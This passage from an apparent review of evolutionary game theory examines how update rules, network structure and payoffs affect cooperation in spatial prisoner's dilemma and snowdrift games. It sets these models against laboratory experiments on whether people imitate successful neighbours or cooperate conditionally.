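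*Evolutionary games on the lattice* (2015) studies the same kind of lattice model under death–birth updating, in which players copy a neighbour with a probability proportional to its payoff. It proves that both strategies coexist when players interact over a long enough range. The proof requires the payoff from meeting the other type to be more than 10³³ times the payoff from meeting one's own. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, because a cooperator earns less from a defector than from another cooperator.

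Proofs are much more common at weak selection, where the game can be treated as a small disturbance of the voter model. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) uses this approach on finite networks, and *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) uses it to obtain a phase diagram for games with two strategies. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), a review of the field, explains that the exact theory now covers any network at weak selection. For stronger selection, the computation grows exponentially with the population and is feasible only on special structures such as stars, where everyone is linked to one central player. Even at weak selection, the largest population for which the review reports an exact calculation has about 5,000 members, while a laptop can easily simulate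 a lattice of 160,000.

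## What changes with other rules and unequal networks

The thresholds so far are for one copying rule, on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Roca and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the rule by running five rules on the same networks and games: proportional imitation, a variant that checks all neighbours at once, the local Moran process, imitate-the-best and the Szabó–Tőke rule. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The resulting 1,681 games form four squares on the T–S plane, one each for the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and the harmony game, in which a player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Each population had 10,000 players with four, six or eight neighbours, and half the players cooperated at the start. They ran each game 100 times for 10,000 sweeps.

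### Which rules help cooperators

Only imitate-the-best gave cooperators a substantial part of the prisoner's dilemma square, mostly on the lattices with six and eight neighbours, which contain triangles. Under the other rules, defectors dominated almost the whole square. On the eight-neighbour lattice, the Szabó–Tőke rule at K = 0.1 gave similar results to proportional imitation. As K rose to 1 and then 10, the outcomes approached those of a well-mixed population.

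These results fit the thresholds that Szabó and others measured. With four neighbours and K = 0.4, cooperators at S = 0 survive up to b = 1.07277, a range that contains only one grid step above T = 1. The range shrinks further when S is negative. At K = 0.1, cooperators died out when S reached about −0.021, less than half a grid step below zero. Under the Szabó–Tőke rule, cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma survive only in a small region at one corner of the square. Roca and colleagues therefore rejected the common view that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the rule.

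Imitate-the-best favours cooperation more because all players along a straight front respond alike, so the front advances as a line. With eight neighbours, cooperators advance if T − S is below 5/3, which is the familiar limit b = 5/3 when S = 0. In the donor–recipient game, the condition on T − S means the benefit must exceed four times the cost. With six neighbours, the limit is T − S = 2, or a benefit of three times the cost. Under the Szabó–Tőke rule with four neighbours and K = 0.1, the benefit has to be about 48 times the cost.

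Rewiring a few links and changing the order of updating mattered less than the rule. Randomly rewiring 1% of the links in the eight-neighbour lattice gave almost identical results, because most of the triangles remained. The order of updating made hardly any difference under proportional imitation. Under imitate-the-best, it mattered mainly for snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3, the region where Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game.

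Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, extended the comparison to rules that ignore what the neighbours earn. Each player had a probability of cooperating, instead of simply cooperating or defecting. This probability started as a random number between 0 and 1, and players then copied another player's or adjusted their own as the game went on. They ran seven rules on six population structures: a population with links redrawn every round, a random graph, a lattice, a scale-free network (in which a few players have very many links), the e-mail contacts of 1,133 people at a Spanish university, and a network of 10,679 users of an encryption program. The table gives their results for T = 3/2, first with a penalty for being exploited and then without.

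| Rule | S = −1/2 | S = 0 | Does the network matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó–Tőke, K = 2 | defection, apart from a small remainder on networks with hubs | more than half cooperate on the scale-free network, fewer on random graphs and lattices | yes |
| Proportional imitation | much the same | much the same | yes |
| Local Moran process, imitate-the-best | some cooperation on every fixed network | some cooperation on every fixed network | yes |
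| Copy a random neighbour | one half on average | one half on average | no |
| Best response in small steps | defection | some cooperation, slowly declining | no |
| Reinforcement learning | 30–40% | 30–40% | no |

Reinforcement learners repeat actions whose payoff exceeded their aspiration level and avoid those whose payoff fell below it. The figures are for an aspiration level between P and R. When it was between R and T, about half the actions were cooperative. These learners ignore other players' payoffs, as do players who copy at random or choose a best response, so Cimini and Sánchez concluded that networks matter only when players compare payoffs with their neighbours.

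The Szabó–Tőke entry for S = 0 seems to show too much cooperation, since T = 3/2 is far above the thresholds that Szabó and others report for lattices without self-play at low or moderate noise, except in the limit on networks of triangles. The graded strategies may explain this. Players who cooperate 5% and 10% of the time earn nearly the same, so selection between them is weak, and in a population of 1,000 chance can determine which strategy spreads. Some cooperation can then remain even if no cluster resists defectors.

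### The benefit-to-cost rule

The best-known result about cooperation on networks is for a different rule, death–birth updating, in which the neighbours of a vacated place compete to fill it. Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006 that, if everyone has z neighbours, weak selection favours cooperation when the benefit of a cooperative act exceeds z times its cost. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* lists the companion results. If the player's own strategy also competes for the place, the benefit must exceed (z + 2) times the cost. If a parent is chosen first, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extended this last result to every starting arrangement of cooperators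 and defectors.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact condition for death–birth updating on any network:

benefit/cost > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

Here tₙ is the average time two random walkers take to meet if they start at the two ends of an n-step random walk. It also measures how long players at that distance have different strategies. The condition requires a cooperator to earn more on average than a player two steps away, who competes with it for a vacant place. On a large network where every player has z neighbours, the right-hand side equals z, because a two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/z.

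If payoffs made no difference, a single newcomer's strategy would have a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players. Selection "favours" cooperation here if a single cooperator has a better chance than that and a single defector a worse one. With 100 players, the cooperator's chance must exceed 1%, but it may be only slightly higher, and most single cooperators still die out. The rule is exact only when payoffs barely influence reproduction, although Allen and colleagues found it accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced a player's fitness by about 2.5%. The threshold b_c2, in contrast, is the point where the steady share of cooperators reaches zero in a very large population at a specific level of noise.

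The weak prisoner's dilemma shows how far apart the two can be. Allen and colleagues write the condition for any game with two strategies as σR + S > T + σP, where σ depends on the network. For the rule "benefit exceeds z times cost" to follow, σ must equal (z + 1)/(z − 1), which is 5/3 with four neighbours. In the weak game, death–birth updating therefore favours cooperation up to b = 5/3. But cooperators don't die out there. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that under weak selection, a game on a large random regular graph develops as it would in a well-mixed population with S raised and T lowered by the same amount Δ. For death–birth updating,

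Δ = [z + S − (T − 1)] / [(z + 1)(z − 2)]

Roca and colleagues label this expression "imitation" and the expression for imitation "death–birth". The labels must be the other way round, because this expression gives the condition with z and the other gives the condition with z + 2.

With four neighbours and S = 0, Δ is (5 − b)/10. At b = 5/3 the effective game has T = 4/3 and S = 1/3, which makes it a snowdrift game in which half the players cooperate. Cooperators take over entirely below b = 15/11, or about 1.36, lose their majority at b = 5/3, and still make up 30% of players at b = 2. The calculation gives no counterpart to b_c2 in the range of the prisoner's dilemma. For pairwise comparison, the same calculation gives Δ = −(b − 1)/2, which worsens the dilemma. This is consistent with the return of the Szabó–Tőke threshold to 1 at high noise.

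### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers sit on either side of a drift that blocks the road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than not getting home. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives the biological example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to break down food. The enzyme feeds their neighbours as well, but a cell surrounded by non-producers may still do better by secreting it than by starving. After rescaling, the payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + q and S = 1 − q, where q = c/(2b − c), b is the benefit and c is the cost. In a well-mixed population, a share 1 − q of the players cooperate.

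Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that, unless q was small, fewer players cooperated on the lattice than in a well-mixed population. When q was large enough, cooperators disappeared from the lattice, although in this game a well-mixed population always keeps some. Villegas and Meloni's critical point on the triangular lattice is an example under the Szabó–Tőke rule. Cooperators there are about to die out at payoffs that would keep 27% of a well-mixed population cooperating.

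Doebeli and Hauert attribute the loss to the shape of the clusters. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma form compact patches, but in the snowdrift game they form thin branching filaments, along which defectors have more cooperators to exploit. Payoffs show why compact patches fail. Suppose a cooperator and a neighbouring defector each have k cooperators among their four neighbours. The cooperator earns k + (4 − k)(1 − q), the defector earns k(1 + q), and the cooperator leads by

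4(1 − q) − k

At q = 1/2, the cooperator's payoff is 1 higher than the defector's when one neighbour cooperates, equal when two do, and 1 lower when three do, so cooperators compete best where they are sparse.

Roca and colleagues turn this into a general argument. In the snowdrift game, the payoffs of cooperators and defectors balance when the share of cooperators in players' neighbourhoods is 1 − q. If copying clusters the cooperators, their share in players' neighbourhoods is higher than in the whole population, so the share in the whole population must be below 1 − q. In a stag hunt the balance point is unstable, and the local surplus of cooperators makes clusters grow until they take over. The argument predicts no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no balance point to shift. But it assumes that a cooperator and the defector next to it have the same number of cooperating neighbours.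 The survival of cooperators in a narrow range above b = 1 depends on contests in which the cooperator has more.

Roca and colleagues dispute that the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game differ as sharply as Hauert and Doebeli thought. The games meet at S = 0, where the payoffs and the well-mixed outcome change continuously, so an abrupt reversal in how clusters behave would be odd. Nowak and May's players copied the best scorer nearby, whereas Hauert and Doebeli used proportional imitation. When Roca and colleagues applied the same rule to both games, the pattern was similar in both. In the snowdrift game with eight neighbours, the lattice raised cooperation for T up to about 1.7 under imitate-the-best, but only up to about 1.15 under proportional imitation. Above those values it lowered cooperation.

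Much of the apparent difference between the games therefore came from the update rules. Network structure still harms cooperation in the snowdrift game when players copy a random neighbour, and it does so over far more of the payoff range than it helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues found that the network made almost no difference under best response, except that lattices shifted the balance point of the stag hunt.

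### Players with many neighbours

People differ greatly in how many others they deal with. The usual model of such a network, the Barabási–Albert graph, grows by adding one player at a time, and each newcomer is more likely to link to players who already have many links. Most players end up with a few neighbours, but a small number, called hubs, have very many. Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that imitation on these networks could lead to almost complete cooperation in games where lattices favour defectors.

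The gain in cooperation comes from adding up payoffs over all neighbours. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, and b = 1.1. If the hub defects, it earns 27.5, far more than its neighbours, so they copy it. As they switch to defection, its payoff falls towards zero, and any cooperator with a few cooperating neighbours can then convert it. If the hub cooperates, it earns 25, which is also far more than its neighbours earn, so they copy it too. Its payoff then rises towards 50, and it becomes almost impossible to convert.

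Roca and colleagues point out that S must be above zero for a cooperator to benefit from extra neighbours whatever they do. With S = −1/2, a cooperating hub loses half a point to every defecting neighbour, and its total is negative if fewer than a third of its neighbours cooperate. Consistent with this, unequal networks raised cooperation most clearly in the snowdrift game in their simulations with proportional imitation. In the prisoner's dilemma the gain was small and depended on the rule. Under the Szabó–Tőke rule the effect faded as K grew.

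If players average their payoffs instead of adding them up, the hub's advantage disappears. The cooperating hub in the example earns 0.5 per game. If all its neighbours cooperated it would earn 1, the same as a player with only two neighbours who both cooperate. Allen and colleagues used averaged payoffs for death–birth updating. On a star, where every other player's only neighbour is the hub, they found that no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. They also calculated the critical ratio of benefit to cost for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Cooperation could be favoured on 71% of them, but the critical ratio was always higher than the average number of neighbours. On a large network where all players have the same number of neighbours, the ratio is about equal to that number, so inequality in itself did not help cooperation.

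Some unequal networks support cooperation better. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 5/2, and linking the hubs of many stars lowers it to 3/2, which is below the average of two neighbours per player. Allen and colleagues attribute this to strong pairwise ties, because cooperation does best when a player's chosen partner is likely to choose that player in return. These results are for weak selection under another rule, so they are only indirect evidence about the Szabó–Tőke rule with averaged payoffs.

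Hubs are also vulnerable to a cost of taking part. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) subtracts an amount γ from each player's payoff for every link. On a lattice this would have no effect, because every player would lose the same amount, but on an unequal network the hubs lose most. Without the cost, a cooperator with 100 neighbours, 60 of them cooperators, earns 60, and a cooperator with four neighbours, two of them cooperators, earns 2. At γ = 0.7 the hub earns −10 and the smaller player −0.8, so the hub's neighbours have no reason to copy it.

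The simulations used 10,000 players with four neighbours on average, K = 0.01, summed payoffs and a probability of 0.001 that a player does the opposite of what it would have copied. At temptation T = 1.1, almost everyone cooperated when the participation cost γ was low, but cooperation dropped suddenly and sharply at about γ = 0.58. The drop occurred at a lower γ when T was larger. Masuda had already reported in 2007 that participation costs cancel the advantage of unequal networks.

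The drop is abrupt, unlike the gradual extinction on lattices. Close to the critical cost, the population switches back and forth between near-complete cooperation and a mixture of both strategies, because a single hub that defects by mistake can trigger a switch. Larger populations switch over a narrower range of γ but no less often, so the two states are not separate phases that would each last forever in an infinite population. The pair approximation badly misjudges the threshold on the square lattice but did better here, putting the critical cost at 0.59. However, it wrongly predicted almost complete defection above that cost, where both strategies survived in the simulations.

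### Strategies that change for outside reasons

In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025) added spontaneous strategy changes to the Szabó–Tőke rule. At each turn, a player switches strategy with probability μ regardless of its neighbours. Otherwise, it compares summed payoffs with a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy. Neither strategy can then die out permanently, so there is no extinction threshold to measure. Mittal and colleagues instead ask whether cooperators make up more than half the population on average.

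When nearly all changes come from outside and selection is weak, they found a formula for any network. In the weak game it reduces to

b < (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

where κ is the mean of two averages, the number of neighbours that players have and the number that their neighbours have. With four neighbours each, cooperators are in the majority only if b is below 0.6. A count of neighbours explains this figure. If outside changes keep scrambling the strategies, half of any player's neighbours cooperate on average. But a cooperator next to a defector has one neighbour who certainly defects, which leaves it 1.5 cooperating neighbours on average, while the defector has one who certainly cooperates, which gives it 2.5. They earn the same when 2.5b = 1.5. In the voter-model limit, random copying builds just enough clustering to give both 2, and the balance point is b = 1. Frequent outside changes destroy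 that clustering.

Unequal networks raise the limit because hubs are over-represented among players' neighbours. If players have four neighbours on average and their neighbours have 12 on average, κ is 8 and the limit is 7/9. However large κ becomes, the limit stays below 1, which is outside the prisoner's dilemma. In simulations with μ = 0.9, Mittal and colleagues likewise found that under strong selection, cooperators had a majority only in the harmony game.

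When outside changes were rare, cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma could be in the majority on sufficiently unequal networks, and stronger selection helped them, probably through the influence of hubs. They cannot be in the majority in a well-mixed population, where the limit of one half from *The Cooperation Ceiling* applies. When outside changes were frequent, stronger selection hurt cooperators on unequal networks. More neighbours helped cooperators in that case, but fewer neighbours generally helped them when outside changes were rare.

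## Whether people copy in this way

All the thresholds so far apply to players who compare their earnings with a neighbour's and tend to copy whoever earns more. To test whether people do this, several research groups have paid them to play the prisoner's dilemma with neighbours on a virtual network. People changed their action more often when a neighbour who had acted differently earned more, but this was partly because they reacted to what neighbours did, whatever the neighbours earned. They also switched so often for no visible reason that clusters of cooperators broke up.

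### People on a lattice

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) recruited 400 biology students at three German universities and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges. In every round, a player chose either to cooperate with all four neighbours or to defect against all of them. Each game paid €0.30 for mutual cooperation, €0.10 for mutual defection, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Players then saw their neighbours' actions and earnings. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 everyone moved to a random new position after each round.

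About 70% of players cooperated in the first round under both arrangements. Cooperation then declined in both, with no significant difference between them, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

A lattice of 16 players leaves little room for clusters, so *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) used a 13 × 13 lattice, on which 169 students in Madrid each had eight neighbours. The students played the weak prisoner's dilemma, earning 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. The instructions called the actions blue and yellow to avoid suggesting that one was better. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with new neighbours every round, then 58 with fixed neighbours again.

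In the first part, cooperation began above 50% and fell to about 20%, levelling off after about 25 rounds. In the second part, with changing neighbours, it stayed around 20% throughout. In the last part it restarted at 32% and declined again to about 20%. The researchers also simulated Nowak and May's imitate-the-best rule on this lattice with these payoffs. Depending on the starting state, cooperation either died out or spread to nearly everyone, and never settled near 20% as it had in the experiment.

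*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, which had 1,229 participants and the same payoff ratios as in Madrid. In it, 625 people played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Over 51 rounds, cooperation on both networks fell from about 60% to about 30%. People with many neighbours cooperated no more than people with few.

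Imitation models had predicted far more cooperation on the uneven network, but only when players compare total payoffs. The participants saw their neighbours' earnings per game instead, so the hubs didn't stand out as they do in the models.

In Madrid and Zaragoza, the same people played with fixed neighbours and then with changing ones, so they already had experience of the game when the second stage began. The German experiment used separate groups, so its comparison is the cleanest of the three.

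### Measuring the copying probability

Traulsen and colleagues also used the 5,760 decisions in their data to estimate how people change their actions. At first, 62% of decisions matched imitate-the-best. The share that didn't match fell by about 4% of its value each round, from 38% to roughly 15% by the end.

They then fitted the Szabó–Tőke function, using the payoff difference between a player and the best-earning neighbour who had chosen the other action. The original rule uses a random neighbour, but the researchers couldn't know which neighbour a player had looked at. The probability of switching rose with the difference, as it does in the rule, and the fitted strength of selection, 1/K, was 1.20 ± 0.25.

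With payoffs in euros, that makes K about €0.83. Mutual cooperation paid €0.20 more than mutual defection, and this gap is 1 in the lattice models, so K is about 4.2 in their units. Cooperators on the square lattice at b = 1.03 die out once K exceeds 1.151, so if everyone followed the rule with this much noise, the threshold for b would be very close to 1.

The fit also leaves out a difference between cooperators and defectors. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, a cooperator whose best defecting neighbour earned the same payoff switched with probability 0.53, and a defector whose best cooperating neighbour earned the same payoff switched with probability 0.31. The Szabó–Tőke rule gives one half in both cases.

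The strongest evidence against the rule comes from players whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had. Under any pure imitation rule, these players never switch. But defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, in 1,400 cases. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though this figure is less certain because it comes from only 45 cases. If a cooperator and its four cooperating neighbours each independently switched 28% of the time, all five would still be cooperating in the next round only 19% of the time.

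A simulation reproduced the decline in cooperation by having players either imitate their best neighbour or choose at random, with the rate of random choice taken from the data. Cooperation followed almost the same curve whether neighbours were fixed or changing. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, extended this work by fitting three rules to the German data and simulating them, including on larger lattices. The lattice raised cooperation only when players imitated their best neighbour and never chose at random. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues caution that other payoffs could change the result.

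### Reacting to what neighbours do

The rival account is *moody conditional cooperation*, in which a player's next action depends on how many neighbours cooperated in the last round and on what the player did in that round, but not on neighbours' earnings. After cooperating, a player is more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours also cooperated. After defecting, a player is unlikely to cooperate, and having more cooperating neighbours makes no difference or slightly lowers the chance.

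The Madrid researchers proposed this rule after sorting the participants by behaviour. Those who "mostly" cooperated or defected did so more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did.

| Type of player | Fixed neighbours, first part | Changing neighbours | Fixed neighbours, last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
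| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

A simulation with this mixture of types reproduced the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings, whereas one in which everyone was the same kind of conditional cooperator reproduced the level but gave too narrow a spread.

With changing neighbours, the Madrid players who had just cooperated were less likely to do so again the more of their neighbours had cooperated. The researchers concluded that conditional cooperation is a form of reciprocity, which is pointless when the neighbours are about to change. The German data don't fit this explanation well, since players there reacted the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing.

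Copying and conditional cooperation are hard to tell apart because a player's payoff depends on the neighbours' actions. In the German experiment, a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earned €0.30k, and a defector earned €0.40 + €0.30k. A cooperator with more cooperating neighbours earns more and has less reason to copy a defector, so both accounts predict that they will keep cooperating. A defector with more cooperating neighbours also earns more, and both accounts predict that they are no more likely to start cooperating.

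In 2014, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues re-analysed all three lattice experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* to try to separate payoff-based imitation from conditional cooperation. The Szabó–Tőke function fitted the German data well but the Spanish data poorly. They then sorted the German decisions by the number of cooperating neighbours. Within each group, the payoff difference no longer predicted who would switch. They also simulated moody conditional cooperators who ignored payoffs, and the switching of these simulated players seemed to follow the payoff difference much as it had in the experiments. Simulated players who followed the Szabó–Tőke rule did not reproduce the conditional cooperation.

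The re-analysis also tested imitate-the-best by moving each player's whole sequence of actions to a random place on the lattice. Between 63% and 76% of real actions matched those of the best-earning neighbour, but matches were about as common after the shuffle. The best earner is nearly always a defector, so players who defect appear to be imitating even if they are not.

### Hiding the payoffs

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, used an experiment to distinguish the two accounts. In Brussels, 144 people played for 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. In five groups, players saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and in the other four they saw only the actions. Players earned 5 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

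Cooperation started at about 50% and fell to between 30% and 40% in both conditions, but people switched differently. The fitted model gives these probabilities of changing action:

| Neighbour's lead in payoff | Payoffs visible | Payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| +10 points | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Payoff differences predicted switching even when players couldn't see them, as would happen if players were reacting to their neighbours' actions. The effect was about two and a half times as strong when payoffs were visible. The re-analysis was therefore right that reacting to neighbours' actions can look like copying, but its conclusion that people ignore payoffs was too strong. The slope with visible payoffs corresponds to a K of about 15.5 points, or 3.9 in the units of the lattice models, which is close to the German estimate.

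The statistical models treated 7,200 decisions by 144 people in nine groups as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that people who see a large gap in earnings may be reacting emotionally rather than deciding to copy success.

### What happens to the threshold

If people are conditional cooperators, the argument for a threshold does not apply. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a simple version of this behaviour to their data. When payoffs are visible, the probability that a player cooperates is about 0.177, plus 0.027 for each neighbour who cooperated in the previous round, plus 0.352 if the player also cooperated in that round.

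Suppose a share ρ of players cooperate. However the cooperators are arranged, players have 4ρ cooperating neighbours on average, because each cooperator is a neighbour of exactly four others. The share in the next round is therefore

0.177 + 0.352ρ + 0.027 × 4ρ

which settles at ρ = 0.33, within the range that the experiment found. The network has dropped out of the calculation, so clustering the cooperators makes no difference. The temptation b doesn't appear either, and because the constant 0.177 is positive, cooperators can never die out. In this model there is neither an extinction threshold nor an absorbing state.

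The network matters again if people respond to neighbours more strongly after cooperating than after defecting, as the moody rule assumes, but the effect is small. Suppose that after cooperating, a player's probability of cooperating again is 0.3 higher if all neighbours cooperate than if none do, and that after defecting, neighbours make no difference. If 33% of players cooperate and 40% of cooperators' neighbours do, clustering adds 0.3 × 0.33 × (0.40 − 0.33), or about 0.7 percentage points, to the share of players who cooperate in the next round.

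Gracia-Lázaro (2012) had reached the same conclusion in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* for a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, which cooperated as much on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The experiment with 1,229 people then confirmed this prediction.

The coefficients may differ between games, however. If people cooperate more readily when the temptation b is lower, the coefficients depend on b, and the share of cooperators would change gradually with it.

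### Fixed neighbours that did help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that earlier experiments had failed because the return from cooperation was too low. They tested the benefit-to-cost rule for death–birth updating with players arranged on a ring, who paid a cost for each neighbour they helped.

Rand and colleagues had 109 Yale students play 50 rounds in the laboratory, each with two neighbours and with a benefit from cooperation six times its cost. Cooperation did not decline significantly when neighbours stayed fixed, but it did when the computer reshuffled positions every round. They then recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds, with two, four or six neighbours and a benefit of two, four or six times the cost. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded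 the number of neighbours and kept falling otherwise. Cooperators clustered only when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and in those games defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators.

This is good evidence that a fixed network can sustain human cooperation, but it doesn't support the Szabó–Tőke rule. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, a defector always earns more than a cooperator next to it, as in the weak game. With a benefit of 6 and a cost of 1, the defector earns at least 6 and the cooperator at most 4, so cooperators would die out under the Szabó–Tőke rule.

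Reciprocity may explain the result better. Eke Rubini, Grujić and Cabrales report that cooperation in repeated games between two people rose above 80% after an initial decline, while groups of three to five behaved quite differently. Reshuffling neighbours prevents clusters, but it also prevents people from rewarding or punishing the same partners, so comparing fixed with reshuffled neighbours can't separate the two explanations. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in earlier experiments even though people kept the same neighbours. But most of those experiments offered lower benefits relative to the number of neighbours, and reciprocity also brings smaller gains when benefits are low.

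Cooperation has not always succeeded when the benefit-to-cost condition was met. On the Zaragoza lattice, the equivalent ratio was 5.67 with four neighbours, yet cooperation fell to 30%. Rand and colleagues object that this experiment had only one run per network. In Brussels, the ratio was 5 with four neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts had expected 45% to 60% of players to cooperate, but fewer did, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. The two researchers suggest that the ratio may have to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin.

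None of these payoffs is in the range where cooperators would survive under the Szabó–Tőke rule. The table shows them rescaled so that mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1 and mutual defection has a payoff of 0.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Temptation T | Sucker's payoff S | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 1.50 | −0.50 | fell from 70% to roughly 15% |
| Madrid | 8 | 1.43 | 0 | fell from over 50% to between 20% and 30% |
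| Zaragoza, lattice | 4 | 1.43 | 0 | fell from 60% to about 30% |
| Yale, ring | 2 | 1.20 | −0.20 | no significant decline |
| Brussels | 4 | 1.25 | −0.25 | fell from 50% to between 30% and 40% |

With S = 0, the threshold is at most 1.078 with four neighbours and was below 1.4 in Szabó and Tőke's runs with eight. A negative S lowers it. The low cooperation on the lattices is therefore consistent with the threshold. The evidence against the rule is that cooperation didn't fall to zero on the lattices and held steady on the Yale ring.

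### Defences of the rule

One defence of the rule is that it describes slower processes than those in a laboratory game. Cimini and Sánchez consider payoff comparison appropriate for biological evolution, where payoff means reproductive success. They point out that in social life people see what others do but often don't know how much they gain from it. Grujić and colleagues likewise limit the conclusions of their re-analysis to people. Habits might also spread slowly through a culture as people copy the successful. Traulsen and colleagues note that most models treat a strategy as a single action, although a person may cooperate in one round and defect in the next without changing strategy.

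Defending the rule this way means accepting that it does not describe how people choose from round to round. It also changes what is copied. Most participants in Madrid were conditional cooperators, so slow cultural change would have to involve dispositions of that kind. But the calculated thresholds apply only to a contest between players who always cooperate and players who always defect. The experiments lasted an hour or two at most and provide no estimate of K for changes over years.

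Spontaneous switching is easy to add to the model, but *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory has concentrated on low mutation rates, where new strategies rarely appear. Adding it removes the extinction threshold, as in Mittal and colleagues' model. At the rates measured in Germany, the lattice also no longer helps cooperation.

The rate might fall if people played for longer. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the German experiment, claims only that exploration prevents cooperation over the time spans experiments can reach. If the unexplained share of decisions kept shrinking by 4% per round, it would drop below 1% after about 95 rounds, but this extrapolates far beyond the 25 rounds played. Cooperation also showed no sign of a late recovery in the longer Spanish experiments. The Madrid researchers think some apparently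 random switches were deliberate attempts to restart cooperation or exploit cooperators. If so, a random term would match how often people switch but not the circumstances in which they do it.

A further defence is that participants in several earlier experiments, as Rand and colleagues point out, didn't learn their neighbours' payoffs and so couldn't copy the successful ones. This can't explain the results of the three lattice experiments, which all displayed payoffs, but it fits the Brussels finding that players respond more strongly to payoffs when they can see them. The rule could then apply only where people know what others earn, and even there, copying success didn't help cooperation. In the decision-level analysis, the odds that a player cooperated were 28% lower when payoffs were visible.
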